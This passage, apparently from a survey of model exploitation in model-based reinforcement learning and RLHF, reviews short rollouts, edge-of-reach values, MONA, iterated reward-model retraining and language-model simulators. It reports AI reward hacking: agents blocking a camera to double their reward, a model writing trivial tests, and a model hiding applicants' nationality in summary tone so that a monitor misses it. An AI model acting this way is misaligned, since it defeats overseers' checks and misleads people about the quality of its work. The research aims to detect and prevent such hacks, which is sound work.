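The proof is short. Write h for the effective horizon. By a known result called the simulation lemma, the return of any one policy can differ between the two models by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

In an inversion larger than ε, the errors on the two policies add up to more than 2ε, so at least one exceeds ε. This is impossible if B is at most ε, and solving B = ε for h gives the formula for H. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, B = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

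The limit is tight. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each step it spends in a room. Action A always keeps it there and action B has a 1% chance of putting it out for good, but the learned model swaps the two actions' effects. At an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A actually earns 11 and always choosing B earns 10, while the model predicts the reverse. Most models do not reach the limit. In the paper's two three-state examples, the largest inversions were 0.66 and 4.35, and the theorem's limits were 8.79 and 8.52. The simpler rule gave limits of 81 and 64, far more than any policy in those examples can earn.

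A small inversion can still be harmful, because lowering the discount factor also changes how loss is measured. In the maze, the three-step path through the wall looks better than the real seven-step path at every discount factor between 0 and 1, since γ³ is always larger than γ⁷. In the real maze, the real path beats the false one by 0.48 at γ = 0.9 but by only 0.008 at γ = 0.5. The inversion has nearly vanished by the theorem's measure, even though the planner still walks into the wall instead of reaching the goal, as the designer still wants.

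The worst-case δ is also hard to know for a neural network. Developers can estimate a model's average error on held-out recordings, but δ is a maximum over every state and action, including unrecorded ones. A maze model that is right about 999 moves in 1,000 and wrong about one wall has a δ of 1, so its safe horizon is only 1 + ε. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states. If states are continuous and a network predicts a single next state, even a tiny error puts all the probability in the wrong place, so nearly every such model would count as completely wrong by this measure.

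### Short rollouts from real states

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, keep the task's discount factor and shorten the rollouts instead. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), alternates between collecting real transitions and training a policy on predicted ones. It starts each rollout from a recorded real state and runs the model for k steps under the current policy. Many short rollouts from states throughout the recordings, which they call branched rollouts, replace a few long ones from the start of the task.

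They prove that the true return of a policy π is at least its return under branched rollouts minus

2r_max [γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m/(1 − γ)],

where r_max is the largest reward, ε_π is how far π has moved from the policy that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's average error on the states and actions it now has to predict. Adding one more step to a k-step rollout lowers the bracket by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and raises it by ε_m/(1 − γ). The extra step is therefore worthwhile as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps if ε_m is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, and zero if it is 0.1 or more.

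In an earlier version of the bound, Janner and colleagues assumed that the model's error under the new policy could be as large as its error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That sum is always larger than ε_π, so the best rollout length was always zero, which means not using the model at all. They then measured the error by training models and testing them on policies increasingly far from the one that collected the data. The error rose with distance, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data. They used this result to justify short rollouts.

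MBPO learned from fewer real interactions than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed. Janner and colleagues conclude that short rollouts combined with an ensemble of models are enough to prevent model exploitation. Because MBPO also uses an ensemble and keeps collecting real data, its results cannot be attributed to short rollouts alone.

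Using the same rollout length for every state is crude. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, learned an estimate of the model's accumulated error around each state and shortened the horizon only where that error was large. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) also adapts rollouts to where the model seems reliable. But rollouts can be too short. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that branched rollouts greatly reduce the accumulated reward error, but that in the extreme case the best policy on them does not account for future rewards.

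### Values at the edge of reach

If short rollouts work by limiting the model's errors, they should do no harm when the model is perfectly accurate. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned dynamics with the true ones. The existing methods got much worse on most tasks.

The problem comes from training the value function, which moves the value of a state toward the reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the next state. Suppose the recordings cover cells 0 to 10 of a corridor, each rollout lasts five steps, and each step moves the agent at most one cell. Cell 15 can then appear only as the last state of a rollout. No rollout continues from cell 15, so training uses its value but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach.

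Suppose that γ is 0.9, that no return can exceed 10, and that the network initially gives cell 15 a value of 20. Even with no reward along the way, training raises the value of cell 14 to 18 and that of cell 10 to about 11.8, and the policy learns to head for cell 15. Because one network estimates all the values, raising cell 14 can also raise cell 15, and the estimates can keep rising. In offline learning the agent never visits cell 15, so nothing corrects the mistake.

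The table gives average scores over six runs on D4RL, where an expert scores about 100. MOBILE was the strongest of the methods that penalize uncertainty about the dynamics. With the true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so the penalty is zero and these methods all become the same algorithm. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Recordings | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
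|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
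| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple environment where each action moves a point around a plane. They used the true dynamics, with 10-step rollouts and a 30-step task. The estimated values exploded, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When they inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which changed the values at 0.4% of states, the policy learned the task.

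RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate for each next state. The ensemble members disagree more at edge-of-reach states because training never updates the values there, so taking the lowest estimate keeps those values low. This applies the worst-case ensemble from reward modelling to value functions. RAVL needs no penalty on the dynamics and, with a learned model, performs about as well as MOBILE.

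Pessimistic penalties like MOPO's may have been correcting the value function by accident, although researchers had credited their gains to avoiding model exploitation. Sims and colleagues found that these penalties tend to be high where RAVL's value estimates disagree, because edge-of-reach states also tend to lie far from the recordings. Model errors are also a poor explanation for the exploding values. They would have had to produce rewards of around 100 million per step, but the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. However, D4RL's learned models are very accurate, and Sims and colleagues expect dynamics errors to matter more elsewhere. The half-cheetah scores also held up fairly well without any remedy.

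Longer rollouts can also reduce the damage, because they discount the value estimate at the end more heavily. At γ = 0.99, that estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 5% after 300. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses this to argue that long horizons become necessary once a designer removes the usual pessimism. Its algorithm, NEUBAY, aims for the longest reliable rollouts and stops each one when the model becomes too uncertain.

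Poor planning over long distances can also come from the planner's objective. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a latent world model's planner succeeded 94% of the time when the goal was 25 steps away and 26% of the time at 100 steps. With a learned objective that reflects how reachable the goal is, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances, so the long horizon did not cause the earlier failures. On another version of the world model, whose predictions drifted away from the encodings of real images, the learned objective succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 70% for a simpler objective based on position. The benefit of a better objective can therefore depend on accurate dynamics.

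### Replanning

Replanning hid much of the damage on the Wall task, partly because the agent keeps replacing predicted states with observed ones. When it replans after every action, errors in the later steps of a plan matter only if they change its first action.

Replanning corrects the state but leaves the model unchanged. When the maze agent stops at the wall and plans again, its model still predicts that the next move will take it through the wall, so it pushes at the wall again. It keeps doing this unless the planner happens to choose another route or something updates the model.

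Many replanning systems plan only a few steps ahead and use a learned value to estimate the reward after that, which can bring back the problem of uncorrected values. *Dream-MPC* plans three steps ahead and subtracts a penalty when its value estimates disagree, because the planner may query them in unfamiliar states. The best number of steps depends on the task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested planners that looked 1, 5 and 9 steps ahead, with a learned value for later steps and a shield to override unsafe actions. The 5-step planner earned much more reward than the 1-step planner and triggered the shield less often. The 9-step planner eventually performed the same as the 5-step one.

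### Multi-step reward hacking

A single graded answer has no horizon to shorten, because it is one action with one immediate reward. Treating each token as a step would not help, because the score arrives only after the last token, so a discount factor of 0 would leave the earlier tokens with no training signal.

For longer tasks, shortening the horizon reduces the effect of dynamics error but leaves each step's reward as wrong as before. Suppose that δ is 0.01 for a world model, and that a separate reward model is wrong by up to 0.01 per step on a scale from 0 to 1. By the formula for B, the dynamics error can distort a policy's return by up to 50% of the largest possible return at an effective horizon of 100, by 9% at 11, and not at all at 1. The reward error can distort it by up to 1% at every horizon.

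It can still stop schemes that take several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, define multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that earns a high return and needs at least two steps, neither of which would be enough alone. Their remedy is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces an action for its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA reinforces an action a in state s only for

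r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to make long plans, but only plans whose individual steps look good to the overseer.

One of the three MONA experiments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box falls in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and earn the reward twice. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so the agent learns to do it only if the later reward counts toward that step. The agent learned to block the camera when trained with a longer optimization horizon, but did the task as intended with MONA. It planned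 with exact knowledge of the grid, so model error did not cause the reward hack.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, on tasks with two steps.

- In the programming task, the model first wrote test cases and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests covered their correctness but not how thorough they were. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced trivial tests and poor code with a high measured reward. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests.
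- In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The correct decision in the data always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more negatively, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never caught it. With MONA, decisions did not depend on nationality, and the score was about the best possible without using it.

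Both training methods received the same rewards for each step, so the difference in their results came from the planning horizon. The programming result may depend partly on the set-up, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

MONA can make agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues point to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Camera Dropbox, noisier approval meant the agent needed a longer optimization horizon to do the task well, although some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacks. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step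 hacks, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected outputs.

### When the approval is learned

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the agent's incentive to influence later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current action, so MONA's safety depends on that approval. If the overseer is an AI judge, the agent can learn to give answers that the judge overrates, as Wang's policies did.

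The approval also must not depend on real outcomes. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each summary and used the result as the approval. The agent learned to encode the nationality in the sentiment of the summary, and the frozen copy responded to it, so the hack returned even though training still covered only one step at a time.

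*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced MONA's exact approval with the output of two learned classifiers, one trained to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking. In the original researchers' released data, ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA with exact approval. The best calibrated version with classifiers never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

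Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, since his runs had 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn a hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. One of the classifiers also needs labelled examples of hacking, while the main attraction of MONA is that it can prevent hacks nobody knows how to recognize.

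Short rollouts replace an action's later consequences with a learned estimate of the value of the state where the rollout stops, and MONA replaces them with an overseer's approval. The value estimate becomes more reliable as it is trained on more real outcomes. MONA cannot correct approval this way, because approval based on outcomes would let the agent gain reward from multi-step hacks again.

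## Correcting the learned model with new data and feedback

Pessimism, reference policies and short horizons restrain the optimizer but don't correct the proxy's errors. Developers can instead identify the errors the optimizer exploited and retrain the proxy to correct them. For planners, Ibarz and colleagues recommend a loop called data aggregation. The agent plans with its current model, executes the plan, adds the real transitions to its data and retrains the model before planning again.

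After one round of this loop in the maze, the model includes the wall that the agent hit. If the model still lacks a second wall, the next plan may run into it, and another round corrects that error. If the environment is finite and deterministic and the model memorizes every transition it has seen, each plan either goes as predicted or exposes at least one wrong prediction. The number of failed plans therefore cannot exceed the number of errors the model started with. This guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because training on one transition can change the predictions for others.

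The loop finds only the errors that make a plan look too good. If the model predicts a wall where there is an open door, the planner never chooses a route through the door, so no new data corrects the mistake. The agent may keep taking a longer route forever, though this is not model exploitation.

### Retraining on the planner's trajectories

Agrawal and colleagues tested the loop with a gradient planner and the DINO-WM world model. In their online variant, the planner searches for actions that lead from the first state of a recorded trajectory to its last. The researchers run these actions in a simulator and train the world model on the resulting states. They used 6,000 trajectories for PushT (where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position), 500 for PointMaze and 1,920 for Wall.

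Their adversarial variant needs no simulator. It shifts each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the model's prediction error, but still trains the model to predict the recorded next state. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials with replanning. CEM, in the last column, takes about ten times as long as the gradient planner.

| Task | Gradient planner, original model | After online retraining | After adversarial retraining | CEM, original model |
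|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | – | 76 | 66 |

Online retraining helped on only one of the three tasks where Agrawal and colleagues tried it. On PushT, the retrained model predicted the planner's trajectories at least as well as the expert ones, but the success rate did not change, so prediction error probably wasn't what limited the planner's success there. Without replanning, online retraining raised CEM's success rate on PushT from 78% to 90% but lowered it on PointMaze from 90% to 62%.

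The adversarial variant did better, but it adds no information about the environment. It makes the model's predictions vary more smoothly around the recorded behaviour, which makes the planning cost easier for a gradient planner to minimize. It cannot reveal a wall missing from the recordings, and it would preserve the wrong positions in the mislabelled Wall data, because the recorded next state is still the training target. New data help most when they correct the error that the planner exploits. When Tian and colleagues corrected the Wall positions, success without replanning doubled.

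### New comparisons on the policy's answers

The counterpart for chatbots is iterated RLHF, in which developers collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model on them and then train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a policy of about 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions.

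The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that distance, provided each round's training restarted from the initial policy. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and none of the researchers' methods eliminated overoptimization completely. In every round, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores once the policy moved well beyond the answers that the gold model had labelled.

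Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though training takes more compute with each round. Reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, which had the same amount of data, so part of the improvement came from the choice of answers to label. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one.

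Wolf and colleagues also found that correcting the reward model may not correct the policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had overoptimized badly did not recover, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting from the initial policy avoided this but discarded anything useful the policy had learned. A planner such as CEM avoids this problem because it searches again for every decision and uses the corrected model immediately. A policy trained inside a world model, as in Dreamer, can retain an exploit after the model is corrected, as a chatbot can.

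These experiments make labeling look easier than it is. The gold model defines the true objective, so its labels penalize every error. Human labelers who reward confident wrong answers would keep doing so in each new round.

Updating the reward model can work well when answers can be checked. *Cooper* (2025) updates it continually while training a policy on mathematics problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on 500 test problems fell from 58% to below 52% after about 120 steps, while the reward rose to nearly its maximum. With continual updates, accuracy ended at 58.05%, about the same as before the drop with the fixed reward model, so the updates mainly prevented a decline.

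Retraining was less successful on clinical counselling and creative writing, which have no answer key. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on the hacks found during training did not prevent reward hacking. The model's accuracy on test comparisons, the usual check, rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Adding explicit penalties for the discovered behaviours, and updating them during training, allowed longer training and produced better answers. This method can penalize a hack only after it has appeared in the policy's answers.

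Some developers let a model generate its own reward signal to avoid the cost of new labels. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that this often fails to produce a reliable evaluator without external human preference data. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator trained together may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

### Searching for the reward model's errors

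Developers can also look for a reward model's errors before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to write answers that one reward model overrates. Its reward for answer y is

R₁(y) − λR₂(y),

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from another reward model, and λ is well above 1. The formula applies only if R₁ is higher than the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the policy receives a much lower reward. The policy therefore learns to write answers that the target scores highly and the other model scores very low.

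The researchers kept the answers with unusually large disagreement, paired each with an ordinary answer and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this process, their attack no longer found weaknesses.

The attack succeeded against three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators agreed that the adversarial answer was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs for the three models, in samples of 50 pairs. People can evidently see many of these errors, but an AI judge may not. For the reward model that had rewarded gibberish, the language model Llama 405B judged the adversarial answer worse in only 24% of pairs,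 though the test was strict because the judge had to prefer the same answer in both orders.

Adversarial training let policies improve for two to three times as many steps as ordinary training, although the best policy was only slightly better in the experiment with a gold reward. It needed no new human labels but took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the pairs resembled one another.

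The labels also depend on the assumption that an answer is bad if the second reward model gives it a low score, which nobody checks during training. If the second model underrates an excellent but unusual answer, the method would teach the first model to reject it. The search also never finds answers that both models overrate. The same weakness limits ensembles, but disagreement proved more useful for finding bad answers than for penalizing them. The disagreement between two reward models trained on the same data had a correlation with the gold score of only −0.05 on ordinary answers, compared with −0.70 on the adversarial ones.

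Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, also train a policy to attack a frozen reward model, but they train an auditor to recognize the attacking policy's answers from the reward model's internal activity. An attacker trained to cheat on code also became more sycophantic, and an auditor trained in one domain helped suppress hacks in others.

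### Comparisons of realism

RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, corrects a world model using comparisons. A labeler sees two imagined trajectories and chooses the more realistic one, because the more successful one may exploit an error in the model, such as by passing through a wall.

The method replaces the reward score in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-probability of the trajectory under the world model T̂. For a trajectory σ,

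ℓ(σ) = the sum over its steps of log T̂(next state | state, action)

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₂)])).

The training loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the labeler's choice. In the experiments, each trajectory was a single transition, so the formula reduces to p₁/(p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the world model gives to the two transitions. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 to passing through a wall and 0.1 to stopping at it, and the labeler picks stopping, the loss is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. Training lowers the loss by moving probability to stopping, and when stopping has a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

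Many comparisons would be wasted on transitions the model already predicts correctly, so RENEW chooses where to ask.

1. An ensemble of three world models predicts the result of every action in each of many starting states, and the program measures how much they disagree.
2. The program picks starting states with probability proportional to the average disagreement, and picks actions at random.
3. It samples several possible next states from the world model. The labeler chooses the most realistic, which the program pairs with each of the others.
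4. The program trains the world model on these pairs, measures the disagreement again and repeats.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained each world model on 500 recorded maze transitions. They then compared RENEW with the same training on starting states chosen uniformly, giving each method 1,600 labels. The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

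| Maze size | Before repair | Uniform choice | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

At five seconds per comparison, a person could provide 1,600 labels in a little over two hours, but the million or so comparisons needed to learn the dynamics from scratch would take about 1,400 hours. Comparisons are therefore more practical for repairing a mostly correct model than for training a new one.

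RENEW needs many comparisons partly because the labeler can choose only among outcomes that the model proposes. If the model gives a 1% probability to stopping at the wall, a sample of two next states includes that outcome about 2% of the time. Otherwise, both samples usually show the agent passing through the wall, and RENEW discards the tie. Confident errors, which a planner can exploit especially well, are therefore the hardest to correct this way.

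RENEW's selection of states for comparison helped on some tasks but not others. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, training on 100,000 comparisons from uniformly chosen states made the model worse, probably by overwriting correct predictions. RENEW cut the error by about a third. Uniform selection did better on two simple control tasks with continuous states when the program sampled two next states at a time. RENEW also relies on disagreement within the ensemble, so it will rarely request comparisons about a wall that all three models fail to predict.

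A program supplied the labels, so the experiments do not test whether people would choose as well. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also did not run a planner on the repaired models. At 97.2% accuracy, about one transition in 36 is still wrong, and a single missing wall can mislead a planner.

People can probably recognize the crudest errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a benchmark with 67,000 human annotations in which people reliably judged violations such as objects passing through one another. But when the warehouse robot's model wrongly predicts that a locked door will open, the predicted scene looks realistic, and a labeler who doesn't know about the lock would have no reason to reject it. People also need images to judge, so a world model that predicts only latent states needs an added decoder to produce them.

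### When the agent cannot safely act

Developers use the same loop for planners and chatbots, collecting new evidence on the states or outputs the optimizer reached and retraining the proxy on it. A planner has the advantage of getting this evidence by acting, but only if it can safely execute plans that its model may have wrongly predicted to be good.

The delivery robot with a limit on constraint cost can do harm while its model is being corrected. If it considers fifty shortcuts close to pedestrians, its model underestimates the constraint cost of about eight of them enough that they appear to be within the limit. The robot takes one of these routes in each round, which corrects the estimate for that route. If a correction doesn't carry over to other routes, the robot makes about eight harmful trips before it stops choosing shortcuts. The maze agent could make the same number of mistakes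 with almost no harm.

Ibarz and colleagues note that real robots always need people to reset experiments, watch the hardware and keep the work safe. Some data that could improve a model are also too dangerous to collect deliberately, such as recordings of cars close to crashing. A company also could not stage the accident that Bhamidipaty and colleagues mention, in which a robotaxi failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along.

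Agrawal and colleagues executed their plans in a simulator, where failures hurt nobody, but a simulator used in place of the real environment is itself a model with errors. Developers who can use neither the real environment nor a good simulator can ask people which imagined outcomes look realistic, as RENEW is designed to do. Corrections to the planner then depend on fallible human judgement, as corrections to a chatbot do.

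## Agents that plan with a learned simulator and a learned judge

Many agents, such as SafeDreamer, depend on both a learned world model and a learned judge. They can check the world model by acting, but not the judge. Some developers also have a language model simulate a whole office or shop for an agent and then grade the agent's work in it.

### How the errors combine

Suppose a robot has to put a glass on a shelf. Its world model predicts an image of how each plan would end, a judge scores each image from 0 to 1, and the robot carries out the plan with the highest score. The last two columns show how the owner would value the predicted ending, if it were real, and the actual ending.

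| Plan | Predicted ending | Real ending | Judge's score | True value of prediction | True value of real ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the glass down slowly | On the shelf | On the shelf | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Toss it | On the shelf, sooner | Broken | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Hold it in front of the shelf | Held in front of the shelf | Held in front of the shelf | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Push it up through the shelf | Halfway through the board | Broken | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

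A plan's score exceeds its true value by the sum of two errors:

(score − true value of the predicted ending) + (true value of the predicted ending − true value of the real ending).

The judge makes the first error and the world model makes the second. For the toss, the whole gap of 0.90 comes from the world model, which predicts something that will not happen, while the judge scores the predicted picture correctly. For the glass held in front of the shelf, the whole gap comes from the judge, which mistakes one position for another. The sum also counts the glass stuck in the board as the judge's error, but the judge scored that impossible picture only because the world model produced it.

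The robot chooses to push the glass through the shelf. If its designer corrects only the world model, the model predicts that tossing or pushing the glass will break it, so the robot holds the glass in front of the shelf instead. If the designer corrects only the judge, the robot tosses the glass. The robot sets the glass down properly only after the designer corrects both.

A learned safety check might not help. A third model that inspects the predicted pictures for broken glass would approve the toss even if it read every picture correctly, because the glass in the pictures is intact.

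A second learned model also gives the search more errors to find. If 1% of bad plans fool the world model and another 1% fool the judge, a search through 100 bad plans has a 63% chance of finding one that fools the world model and an 87% chance of finding one that fools either model. The harm from the two models' errors does not necessarily add up, though. On Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, a hard search with the learned scorer did less badly with learned dynamics than in the true simulator, perhaps because the learned dynamics kept the planner from finding the plans that the scorer overrated most.

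### Language models as simulators

A simulator for an agent that works through text has to predict a web page, a program's output or a customer's reply. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey such simulators, which they call text world models, in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. A language model can make the prediction itself or write a program that serves as the simulator.

The survey cites a study in which fine-tuned language models predicted single steps with about 99% accuracy in structured text games such as ALFWorld, a simulated household. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 50-step prediction is entirely correct about 61% of the time. Web pages are harder to predict because they are long and each action changes little, so some simulators predict only a description of the change. In one comparison cited by the survey, these descriptions worked about as well as full pages for short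 plans, but their performance degraded fastest as plans grew longer.

*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both simulator and judge. Its method, Simia-RL, gives OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini a description of the agent's tools, an example of a completed task and the interaction so far. After each tool call, o4-mini writes a simulated reply from the tool. The replies don't come from a database, so this kind of simulator has to invent details such as a customer's address. At the end, o4-mini also decides whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

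Li and colleagues trained agents first on simulated examples, then with 64 steps of reinforcement learning using this simulator. They tested the agents on two benchmarks with working tools, τ²-Bench for airline and retail customer service and OfficeBench for office software. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Original model | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
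|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-Bench | 23.8 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-Bench | 14.7 | 40.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2 | 42.6 | 49.6 |

The simulated reward therefore led to real improvement, although most of the gain came from the earlier training on examples. The results don't show what would happen in a longer run. Reward hacking never began before step 68 in the rubric experiments of Wang, Hao and colleagues, so 64 steps may be too few to reveal it, though steps in different experiments aren't strictly comparable.

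When one model serves as both simulator and judge, its simulation errors can lead it to approve failed plans. If it wrongly simulates a successful refund, for example, it later treats that result as evidence that the agent completed the task. The verdict would be wrong for a real shop, even though it fits the simulated one.

### How accurate the simulators are

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such reports are wrong. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a system that manages a mutual fund. For each call, a language model received the environment's complete state and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. Running the code gave the correct answers. The table shows how often seven leading models predicted the resulting state exactly.

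| Changes to the state | Tool calls | Correct states, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

The partial recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes that follow a single pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

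The measure is strict because one wrong field makes the whole state wrong. In about a quarter of the failures with three or more changes, the correct state included something like a timestamp, which no model can know without running the code. A wrong timestamp may not matter to an agent in training, but other errors clearly would. Four models rejected a valid request to record three wildlife sightings, inventing reasons such as an invalid latitude, and models often left out new records that a tool should have created.

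Many of these errors don't show up in the tool's reply. With five changes, the model GLM-5 gave the correct reply 90% of the time and the correct state 2% of the time. An agent, or a judge that reads the transcript, would not detect the error until a later step depended on the missing change.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model with 4 billion parameters for the task. It predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best large model, but its accuracy also fell to 2% at five changes.

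These figures are for models that answered without reasoning first, so o4-mini, which does reason first, might do better. But the test was easier than Simia-RL's task in that each model received the true state before every call. A simulator without a database has to reconstruct the state from the conversation, and its earlier mistakes carry over. The tool calls also came from an ordinary agent that was not rewarded for exploiting the simulator's errors. A policy that earns reward from the simulator may find worse errors, just as Bakshi and Bose's planner proposed plans that their scorer ranked far less accurately than the held-out pairs.

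### Running the tools and simulating the user

A developer can avoid many of these errors by running real software and simulating only what the software cannot supply. In *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a company's rules as database constraints. If an agent tries to book a full room, the database rejects the booking. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to satisfy the customer by changing the database.

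No judge grades the conversation. The reward depends on how many rows of the database differ from a target that the program has stored in advance. If D₀ rows differ at the start and D_t differ after turn t, the agent's progress is

P_t = 1 − min(D_t, D₀)/D₀,

and the reward for the turn is the change in P_t, or a fixed penalty if the agent tried to break a rule. If the target needs four new rows, adding one of them earns 0.25, and adding an unwanted row afterwards loses 0.25. The comparison ignores timestamps and automatically generated identifiers, so the agent doesn't lose reward for the differences that made EnvSimBench so strict.

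On τ²-Bench, training with this method raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter model from 40.7% to 79.5%. This gain combines the effects of new training examples and reinforcement learning, so it does not isolate the benefit of real execution. A language model wrote the database rules, so they are also learned in one sense, and if it left out a rule, the agent could learn to break it. But a developer can read and test a database constraint much more easily than a neural network's predictions.

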